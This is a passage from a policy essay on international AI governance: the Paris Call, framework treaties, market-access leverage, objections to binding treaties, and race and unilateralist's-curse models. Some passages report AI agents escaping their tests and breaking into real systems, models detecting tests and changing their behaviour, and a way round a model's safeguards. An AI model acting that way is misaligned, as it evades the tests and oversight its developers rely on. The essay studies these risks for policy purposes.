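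France started a separate initiative, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands joined it, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power.

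Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He didn't specify a treaty, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley is due in Geneva in 2027. The signatories could use it to present results from an incident-reporting pilot or to open negotiations on a binding text.

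### How standards could become obligations

The usual legal route from cooperation to limits is a framework convention followed by protocols. States first ratify a general treaty that sets a shared aim, creates institutions and requires member states to exchange information. They then negotiate specific limits in protocols, which are separate treaties that each state can accept or refuse.

Protecting the ozone layer is the best-known success. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required states to cooperate on research and monitoring but didn't require them to cut their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol committed its parties to halving their use of the main ones by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those chemicals out. The protocol also lets a large majority of the parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new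 limits bind every party without another round of ratification.

An AI framework could begin by requiring states to report serious incidents, name a national contact point and recognise tests done to a common standard. A first protocol might require testing every model above a threshold, and a second might require states to stop models that fail. An adjustment rule like the Montreal Protocol's would be especially useful for compute thresholds, which become outdated as training methods improve.

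A framework is easier to join because a government can accept the reporting duties before it decides on limits. But this also lets a government take credit for joining and then refuse every protocol. Governments may be slow to ratify even an undemanding text, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows.

The layered design described in The Indian Express would rely more on national law, leaving international negotiators to settle only the testing thresholds and the inspections. With so few developers at the frontier, a small inspectorate might be enough. National rules could also take effect long before a treaty did. But the design needs legislation in the United States and China, and US officials have rejected international control.

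About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, suggested a narrower starting point in October. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, CNA reports. Governments could create such a body with less agreement about AI's long-term dangers, and widen its powers later.

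### Whether voluntary rules become binding

Voluntary standards sometimes become binding very quickly. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on sharing information about radioactive releases that could cross borders. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 made a treaty urgent, and negotiators used the guidelines as a starting text. By September governments had agreed a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force the following month.

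Other voluntary rules never become binding. Governments adopted a set of non-binding principles on forests in 1992 and have never agreed on a global forest treaty. The UN climate convention adopted the same year led to binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol, but only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which now guides climate policy, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it.

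Protecting the ozone layer was easier because only a few companies made the chemicals that damaged it, and only a few companies make AI. It also helped that those companies could sell substitutes, but nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable model.

Some voluntary AI rules have already become stricter within individual countries. After companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish them and to report critical safety incidents. The White House Accord has also become more specific. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to see whether companies have kept their promises,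 but the accord is still voluntary.

Soft rules can also become an excuse for not going further. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed the Call in September. In October her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Both positions can be sincere, but a government that thinks its own rules are enough has less reason to spend years negotiating an international agreement.

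Voluntary rules need a crisis, or legislators who want to make them law, before they become binding. None of these examples suggests that time alone is enough. The gradual approach is therefore partly a way of preparing for a crisis, and it would fail if the first disaster were one that nobody could recover from. Supporters of a ban would add that the gradual approach is slow. Even the ozone agreements took nearly four years to get from the signing of the framework to the first binding limits. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would fall more than sixtyfold in that time.

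### Market access as leverage

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose making tests and audits a condition of market access, which would give the willing countries a stronger tool than an appeal. Their plan relies on a coalition of middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China that have economic or diplomatic weight. French President Emmanuel Macron also argued in November that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

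Part of the legal basis already exists. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A single country can also have some effect. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. However, those changes cost OpenAI little, and the US government didn't object.

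A costly condition is harder to impose. Suppose each model sells for a year, and a company makes a share s of its profits in the coalition's countries. If the coalition insists on tests that delay the model's release everywhere by T months, and the company earns nothing from it while waiting, obeying is worthwhile only if

T / 12 < s

If the coalition can put a quarter of the company's profits at risk, it can obtain a delay of up to three months. The limit could be longer, because the company would keep selling its older models, or shorter if a rival took its customers during the delay. If the coalition delays the release only in its own markets, the company will probably comply, but it can sell the untested model everywhere else.

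Market access also provides little leverage over models that a company uses only internally, including those it uses to develop better AI. It doesn't work well against developers that publish their models for anyone to download, or against Chinese companies that earn most of their money at home.

When a company's home government objects, the leverage can fail altogether. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to do the same. Within a year the EU suspended the charge for those flights. The dispute helped to produce a global scheme in 2016, though it was weaker. Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

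The home government of a frontier AI developer can also cut off supply to other countries. When the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers abroad lost access whatever their own governments wanted. A coalition that threatens to exclude American models has to be able to manage without them. That is one reason Finland and Estonia want Europe to invest in its own frontier models. Doing so would give the coalition more leverage, but it would also increase the number of developers that an agreement has to restrain.

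## The case against a binding treaty

Some people think governments shouldn't use a treaty to restrain frontier developers, whatever its terms. Some of them think it is too early to settle the rules. Others object to giving an international body power over national decisions, fear that it would abuse that power, or expect rivals to cheat. Other people would welcome an agreement but don't expect one until something goes badly wrong.

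### Fixing the rules too early

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) first argue that limits on frontier models would put some of AI's benefits at risk. They expect AI to speed up science, improve health care and strengthen cyber defence, with the United States gaining most because it leads. They think the limits would provide little protection in return, because they read recent research as showing that AI is unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats.

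McBride and Thierer also doubt that governments could agree on what the rules should require. A nuclear treaty has the clear aim of stopping particular weapons from spreading, whereas "safe" AI is a much vaguer goal. Even within one country, people disagree about how a well-behaved model should act, and they think countries with different political traditions would disagree far more. Whoever defined safety might also end up deciding what models can output, which in the United States could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

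The concern about speed has shaped American policy. Within hours of taking office in 2025, President Trump repealed an order that made frontier developers share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, recalls that Trump saw the order as a threat to innovation and to the American lead over China. This argument has more force against a treaty than against the federal rules Loesel discusses, because Trump could repeal his predecessor's order alone, but changing a treaty usually requires other governments to agree.

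Treaty supporters have a good answer on definitions. An agreement can cover a few abilities that almost every government fears, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, without settling what a fair or well-behaved model is. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons and to work out how to verify which models could build them, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

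Events have also weakened the claim that the dangers are exaggerated. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025, about a year and a half before AI agents escaped their tests and broke into real systems. Those incidents are evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but not that a model could cause a catastrophe. How much useful work to give up to guard against one is therefore still a matter of judgment. Supporters of a treaty would rather start with rules that are too strict, because governments can relax them later, but officials are often slow to give up a rule.

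### The US government's objection

The US government objects to international control as such, so a better-drafted treaty might not win its support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", ABC News reports. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Kratsios supported international dialogue, but he told other governments to make laws for their own people, as Congress would for Americans.

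The US position predates the events of the summer. In February, at a summit in India, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, along with "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Trump repeated the position before Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

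A serious objection to a binding treaty is that it would weaken accountability. Americans who dislike their country's AI laws can vote for different legislators, but they can't vote out the head of an international agency. Countries also differ in how much risk they will accept for the sake of new medicines or economic growth, and national laws can reflect those differences.

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* replies that sovereignty offers little protection from disasters that begin abroad. Its examples are a pandemic caused by a weapon designed with AI's help, a new kind of self-spreading cyberthreat, and a war between the United States and China over who reaches superintelligence first. Solid evidence supports the general point. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to about 150 countries within days and disrupted hospitals in Britain, whose laws could do nothing about its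 source. The claim that AI will cause something much worse is a forecast.

The accountability argument also applies to some treaties more than others. Under the conditional treaty, each government would enforce the rules at home, so Congress could write them into American law. The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997. MIRI's draft would give an international council far more power, but the United States would have a veto there. Countries without a veto would have the best reason to complain about lost sovereignty, because the council could change the treaty without their consent.

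### Who controls the authority?

A body that decides who may train the most powerful models would have great power. Its officials could favour their own countries' companies, suppress models that embarrass them or keep the technology for themselves. With national authorities, a company or researcher can at least move to another country. The economist Bryan Caplan made a broader version of this argument in 2008. He thought that oppressive governments are less stable when there are freer and richer countries to compare them with, and that a world government would remove the comparison.

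A US case from June 2026 suggests how an authority might behave. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly giving the company as little as ninety minutes to comply. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the government disclosed no specific threat. Researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued that other available models could do the same things. Access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days, on terms officials had negotiated in private. An international agency with similar powers could treat every developer in the world this way, and they might have no court to appeal to.

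But a national government behaved this way, so the case counts equally against leaving the power with national governments. The Atlantic Council piece recommends legislation to set a clear, public process. A treaty could include similar protections, such as published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal, though none of the main drafts does this thoroughly.

Supporters can also point to the IAEA, which has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government. The example only partly supports their case, because the agency's inspectors report what they find and can't close a reactor. An AI agency confined to inspection would have similarly limited powers. The objection is much stronger against a single consortium with the sole right to build advanced AI, or a council that two governments control. Both Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that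 the power of AI shouldn't be concentrated in one company or country, and a treaty that favoured its most powerful members could fail that test.

MIRI's reply is that an unrestrained race might leave even fewer people in control. Nobody has good evidence about which danger is greater.

### Would violators gain the lead?

McBride and Thierer think a treaty would restrain only the governments that take their legal duties seriously. In their view, states break such promises when their security or prosperity is threatened, and agreements on AI "will never bind illiberal nations". If the United States accepted limits, its rivals could catch up with or overtake it. They also worry that authoritarian governments would use the negotiations to weaken international norms, as they say Russia and China have done with rules for the internet.

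The Biological Weapons Convention is a better example than any McBride and Thierer use. The Soviet Union joined the convention, which entered into force in 1975 and had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its germ warfare programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspections, and inspectors have confirmed that its members destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Inspections evidently help but don't prevent all cheating, and these cases don't show whether they could work for AI.

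Later events give less support to the idea that authoritarian states would be the ones to refuse. McBride and Thierer cited China's refusal to sign a non-binding text on military AI. But in September 2026, China called for shared global governance of AI while the United States rejected it, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

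China gave up very little by making these statements. Its ambassador told the Security Council that every country should be able to choose AI technology as it sees fit, and he urged governments to promote open-source models, which are hard to recall or restrict once people have downloaded them. So there is now evidence that China would talk about a treaty, but not that it would accept intrusive inspections or keep its word.

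Treaty supporters mostly accept that trust isn't enough. Wagman, who proposes a pact with enforceable brakes, recognises that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is restrained too. How much confidence is enough depends on what cheating would cost. Suppose that, compared with an unrestricted race, a country gains R if both sides keep the treaty and loses L if its rival cheats successfully. If the probability of successful cheating is q, joining is worthwhile when

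q < R / (R + L)

If being cheated would hurt three times as much as mutual restraint would help, the country should join only if the chance of successful cheating is below 25 per cent. McBride and Thierer would probably rate the harm of being cheated very high, because they regard technological leadership as essential to American security. Someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence would rate it much lower, since the race would end in disaster whoever won. If the harm were only a tenth of the benefit of mutual restraint, joining would make sense even with a 90 per cent chance of successful cheating. Much of the disagreement about violators therefore comes from disagreement about whether winning the race would be worth anything.

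### Is agreement impossible without a crisis?

Even supporters of binding rules may think governments won't agree to them under present conditions. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore.

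Skeptics of a binding treaty argue that the United States has no incentive to let other governments help decide the rules, because it can regulate its companies by itself. They say China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and middle powers are afraid of losing access to the best models. They also argue that the institutions that would supervise developers lack money and expertise. When Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023, for example, it promised £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Finally, skeptics say governments can't agree on rules while they disagree about basic facts, including what the models can do.

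A crisis could change this by making delay more harmful and giving a few officials the authority to get past the usual vetoes. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter international rules for banks. But Wilkinson and colleagues don't think every crisis leads to good rules. They describe the global response to COVID-19 as disjointed and warn that the opportunity passes once attention moves elsewhere.

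Recent talks on autonomous weapons support their pessimism. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. Nearly a hundred countries had wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, which is the spoiler case of the unilateralist's curse. If each of 128 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that none would block it would be only about 28 per cent. A majority vote would remove the single-state veto, but in Geneva it would have produced a treaty that major military powers didn't want to join.

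The historical evidence for the crisis theory is suggestive but thin. Wilkinson and colleagues study three crises in detail, which can show how a crisis leads to new rules but not how often governments make rules without a crisis. Governments sometimes do, as when the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anybody had stationed them there. That was probably an easier promise to make than one limiting frontier AI, which the leading powers badly want, because both superpowers already had missiles that could reach their targets from the ground.

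The hacking incidents of 2026 were a limited test of the theory. They helped bring about appeals, a voluntary accord and talks about an emergency channel between Washington and Beijing, but not a binding agreement. Perhaps the incidents weren't serious enough. They may also show that governments can respond to a crisis with measures that demand very little.

Wilkinson and colleagues still recommend writing "off-the-shelf" treaties now, with agreed red lines, and giving safety institutes formal emergency duties. According to the recommendations on Chatham House's website, crises usually bring existing mechanisms into use and seldom create new ones. If that is right, the difficulty of reaching agreement today is a reason to start drafting. What happened after Chernobyl supports this advice, because negotiators already had guidelines to work from.

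### What opponents offer instead

Opponents of a treaty generally favour a mix of national law, voluntary promises and technical cooperation. McBride and Thierer say international dialogue on AI safety is wise, as long as it doesn't lead to binding limits.

In the United States, the national part is still largely voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework in which companies can give the government access to frontier models thirty days before release, so officials can look for cybersecurity threats. Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues generally welcome the order in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. DeBlanc-Knowles thinks it will help the government protect its own systems, but lists the framework's voluntary nature among the challenges.

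MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend exchanges between US and Chinese technical experts instead of arms control negotiations. The experts would compare methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither side would have to make concessions. The talks would exclude disputes over chip exports. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic.

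Even modest cooperation takes time. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents in September, but it wasn't working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The United States moved faster with its partners, signing a declaration with nine of them that month on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic pressure. The Trump administration is evidently willing to cooperate on AI when it doesn't have to accept limits on American developers.

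The main example of voluntary promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, which sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
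- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with what they reveal.

If an auditor found that a model could escape its test environment, for instance, the board committee should make sure that engineers fixed the problem, but the company could lawfully keep training the model in the meantime. There is also no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could reach different conclusions about similar models.

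Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Connor Martin, a former US official, objects in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody could prove a company had broken a promise worded that way. The agreements he used to negotiate had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", but it contains no penalty if they don't.

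Martin thinks commercial incentives matter more than the wording. Companies will move money from improving their models to making them safer only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, so even a company that wants to slow down is under pressure to keep selling better models. Martin's view is partly a judgment about how executives will behave, but it is reasonable. A binding rule that applied to all competitors would reduce the pressure.

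The accord's defenders can point to its speed. The companies signed it seventeen days after Amodei called for slower development, while the Council of Europe's convention still isn't in force two years after opening for signature. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", but Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for Congress to turn the controls into law. CNA reports that the White House announced in December that the companies "will aim to have" board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

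Turning the accord into American law would address much of Martin's criticism, but it wouldn't restrain developers in China, and none of the signatories is Chinese. The stricter Congress made the controls, the more American companies would complain that their foreign competitors didn't have to follow them.

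## Whether the curse describes rivalry between states over AI

In the unilateralist's curse, every agent wants what is best for all, and the group goes wrong only because the most optimistic agent decides. Companies that complain about unrestricted foreign competitors have a different concern, which is losing a race. A government might develop dangerous AI too early because it has misjudged the danger, as in the curse, or because it thinks being first is worth the danger, as in a race. A treaty could fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

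### How well the assumptions fit

Bostrom and colleagues assume that agents care only about the common good, and that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. These assumptions fit rival states poorly. An American official who would welcome a superintelligence under American control may dread one under Chinese control. As Rendall and colleagues note, President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

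Evidence of a race is weaker on the Chinese side. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Even the US government has been inconsistent, letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Motives can also be mixed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some UN Security Council vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement about what would be good for the world.

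The assumption of a common good fits better if the danger is extinction, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill its makers too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that states would have much less reason to break a treaty once they understood this. But a government may fear both extinction and defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

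The curse model also assumes that agents make independent errors, which is probably only partly true for frontier AI. Armstrong expects especially wide disagreement about rare disasters, because there is little data and the estimates depend heavily on each expert's model. Secrecy would also keep governments from correcting one another. But testers in different countries may use similar methods on similar systems. Frontier models can often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A model that behaved well only during tests could lead both American and Chinese testers to overestimate its safety.

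In the aerosol example, one release changes the temperature for everybody, whether or not a second country would have done the same. By contrast, training a frontier model may have little effect outside the laboratory unless the model escapes or the developer releases it. Reaching superintelligence would also probably take many training runs, so governments would have several chances to change their minds. A second developer matters too, because it can pressure the first or cause its own accident.

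Publishing a model's weights is a much closer match. One developer can do it alone, and afterwards anybody can use the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) stresses that a release cannot be undone, partly because the weights usually fit in a file of less than 256 gigabytes, which people can copy without leaving a trace. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer can also no longer monitor how people use the model. It also reports that an open model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

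The curse can occur even when the harm is reversible, but irreversible harm makes it worse. When the US government objected to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could switch it off. Nobody could switch off a model whose weights had been published, or a superintelligence that had escaped.

Finally, several agents must be able to act. Few are currently at the frontier, and most of those are in two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects are a long way behind, but the number of capable actors should grow as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. By September 2022, training an equally powerful model would in theory have cost about $450,000. Persuasion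 warns that falling costs could eventually put superintelligence within reach of terrorist groups. The curse may therefore become more relevant over time, unless someone builds superintelligence first.

### A race between teams that know the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the other cause of premature development. The teams in its model know exactly how much risk they add by neglecting safety, but they may still neglect it in order to win.

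In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

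A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, the race depends mostly on ability, so neglecting safety brings little advantage.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better for it than letting a rival win by s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added a risk of ε for nothing. It therefore stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

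s × e / μ = 1 / n

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, it gives exactly 1, so there is no disaster. With five teams and the same values, it gives 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity between the five teams would cut that chance to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens when teams know more. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

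| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If all abilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. When its ability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.3 and e is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. It goes no higher because the runner-up would then find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

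More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in those conditions and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Public information can also be safer than private information when ability and enmity both count for little.

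In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers today know much more about their own progress and can test their rivals' released models, so the present is probably closer to the more dangerous cases, in which developers know more.

The paper recommends building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues for a single global project, much like the MAGIC consortium. It concedes that this might take unprecedented coordination, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of its founding states.

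The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e. The model also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it can't show whether states would accept a ban, and that a team that falls behind has no time to catch up or steal the leader's work. The claim that rivalry tempts developers to neglect safety doesn't depend on these details. The claim that knowing rivals' progress makes things worse depends on them more, but it should still worry people who draft treaties, because inspections would show each government how far the others had got. If the treaty also set a limit that governments obeyed, they couldn't use this knowledge to race. If it only required them to report their progress, it might increase the temptation to neglect safety.

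### What happens when states expect a private gain

An example shows how a private gain changes the curse. Suppose three governments can each launch a project whose true value to the world is −1, and their errors in estimating that value are independent with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples. If all three care only about the common good, each has a 15.9 per cent chance of going ahead by mistake, and there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will.

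Now suppose that each government also expects a private gain, g, from being first. It goes ahead if

V* + d + g > 0

When V* is −1 and g is 1, they cancel out, so a government goes ahead whenever its error d is positive, which has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the three governments goes ahead is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

Sharing evidence helps with the errors. If the governments pool everything they know and all rely on the average of their three estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to about 0.58. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then:

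| Private gain | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates | True value known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 19% | 0% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 50% | Indifferent |
| 1.5 | 97% | 81% | 100% |

Without a private gain, pooling evidence nearly solves the problem. With a gain of 1, the risk is still 50 per cent even when evidence is pooled. With a gain of 1.5, the harmful project is certain to go ahead if governments have perfect knowledge, because each correctly concludes that it would benefit overall. The example generously assumes that governments count all the harm to the rest of the world against their own gain.

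A treaty would therefore also have to change incentives, because discussion alone leaves the motive to race. It could impose a penalty of 1 on any government that goes ahead, for example through trade restrictions, or give those that hold back a benefit of the same size. If the private gain is 1, either measure would lower the risk to 40 per cent with separate estimates and 4 per cent with pooled ones. Penalties alone would still leave the curse in place. The argument on the If Anyone Builds It website relies on both discussion and incentives. The hope is that most governments will come to understand the danger. If one leader doesn't, the expectation is that an alliance of major powers will intervene and change that leader's incentives.

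The private gain may also be smaller than states believe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would harm the participants so much that controlling its development makes sense even for purely self-interested states. If so, a state that races misjudges its own interests. In a note to their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues mention the possibility that a selfish agent may overestimate how much it will benefit. The result would be closer to the winner's curse, and better information would then help more than the table suggests. But if a state could control a superintelligence, the gain might be enormous, and a government that believes it can do so won't give up the race because of a general argument.

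### What happens when everyone makes the same mistake

The curse also weakens if governments do not judge independently. Three governments that make exactly the same error, as in the earlier case of the single scientific report, behave like one, so without any private gain the chance of a harmful project is 15.9 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 32 per cent.

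If all three governments replaced their own judgments with one equally accurate test, the risk would fall from 40 to 16 per cent. If they kept separate tests and decided by majority, it would fall to about 7 per cent, because at least two tests would have to be wrong at once. It might therefore be better for safety institutes to test models in different ways and decide together than to agree on a single method.

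A shared bias is worse than a shared random error. If every test overlooks the same danger, even one government deciding alone is likely to approve a harmful project. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this optimism is unrelated to the curse. A vote wouldn't correct it, so governments would need better evidence, or a rule that requires more than a favourable test result before a developer can go ahead.

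### Who has applied the curse to AI

In 2016, Armstrong applied the curse to companies as large as Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Apple, which can introduce a new product to a huge number of people at once. If the product is very popular but harms a large group, for instance by automating an entire profession, he thinks governments are unlikely to succeed in regulating it away afterwards. He argues that the company should therefore allow for the curse rather than simply trust its first judgment, though it may still decide to go ahead. He thinks smaller companies have less need to worry because governments can more easily regulate their products later.

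This advice is for a company making its own decision. To follow it, executives have to discount their own optimism, which is hard when they also expect to make money. It doesn't require an international agreement, although Armstrong thinks such agreements help.

Rendall and colleagues mention the curse only briefly, while discussing how competition leads developers to neglect safety. So in their account, honest disagreement makes a race worse. They don't use the curse to argue for a treaty. They expect better training methods to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would undermine any restriction, and they have more hope for joint safety research.

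They also describe a beneficial counterpart to the curse. If a single state learns how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and shares the method, other states are likely to adopt it. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The example is a good one because the devices made both countries safer without taking away either one's deterrent. But a safety method that delayed a new model by a year would be much harder to spread among states that are racing.

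The curse closely fits the release of open weights, except that developers don't publish their models only for the common good. Publication can also improve their reputation, help them recruit researchers and get outsiders to improve the model for free. A developer with these motives might publish a model even after hearing every other expert's objections.

Few writers seem to apply the curse to an AI treaty. Arguments for international rules more often start from competition. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and describes the obstacle as a collective action problem because AI's potential benefits are too great to give up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats international coordination as essential because a race may be hard to avoid without it. Both arguments hold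 even if governments are not well-meaning, so they are a safer basis for a treaty between the United States and China.

The curse is more useful for thinking about agreements among allies than among rivals. The British and Canadian safety institutes, for example, could disagree in good faith about whether a model was safe to release, even though their countries are not competing for global dominance.

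## Whether a threshold can track danger

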